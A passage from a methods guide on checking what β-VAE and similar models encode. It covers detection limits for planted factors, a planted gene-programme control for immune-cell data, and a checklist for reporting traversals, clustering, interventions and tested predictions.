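| Mark of 8 by 8 pixels | 192 | 3.2 |
| One pixel | 3 | 25.5 |

A β-VAE can therefore encode a tint too faint to see in a traversal, yet fail to encode a clearly visible dot. These figures are only a guide. In a real model, the factor also competes with others for a limited number of dimensions, so the detection limit has to be measured.

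The same control works for other data. For immune cells, one could pick 20 of the 2,000 genes at random and raise their counts in a random 5% of cells. If DRVI finds the planted programme, most of those genes should be among the 20 highest-ranked for one direction. A random list of 20 genes would contain 0.2 of them on average.

The planted factor should resemble the property of interest in size and in how it relates to other properties. Zoom and lemon quality are correlated, so finding an independent tint doesn't show that the procedure could separate them. Planting a second factor correlated with the first tests this more directly.

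### What to report

A report on a learned code should state:

- the model, the training data, the number of seeds, and how the run in the figures was chosen;
- how many dimensions or directions the code has, how many were inactive and how many someone examined;
- the starting codes, range and steps of each traversal, and any re-encoding check;
- which codes went into PCA or clustering, with the scaling, distance, settings and null comparison;
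- who named the dimensions or groups, and whether they knew what to expect;
- which data served for training, exploration and testing;
- every prediction tested, as worded before the test, with its result and the exceptions;
- every intervention, with the measured change in the output, or a statement that there was none;
- the weakest planted factor that the procedure found, and the number of false alarms;
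- whether the evidence supports prediction, control, isolation or use.
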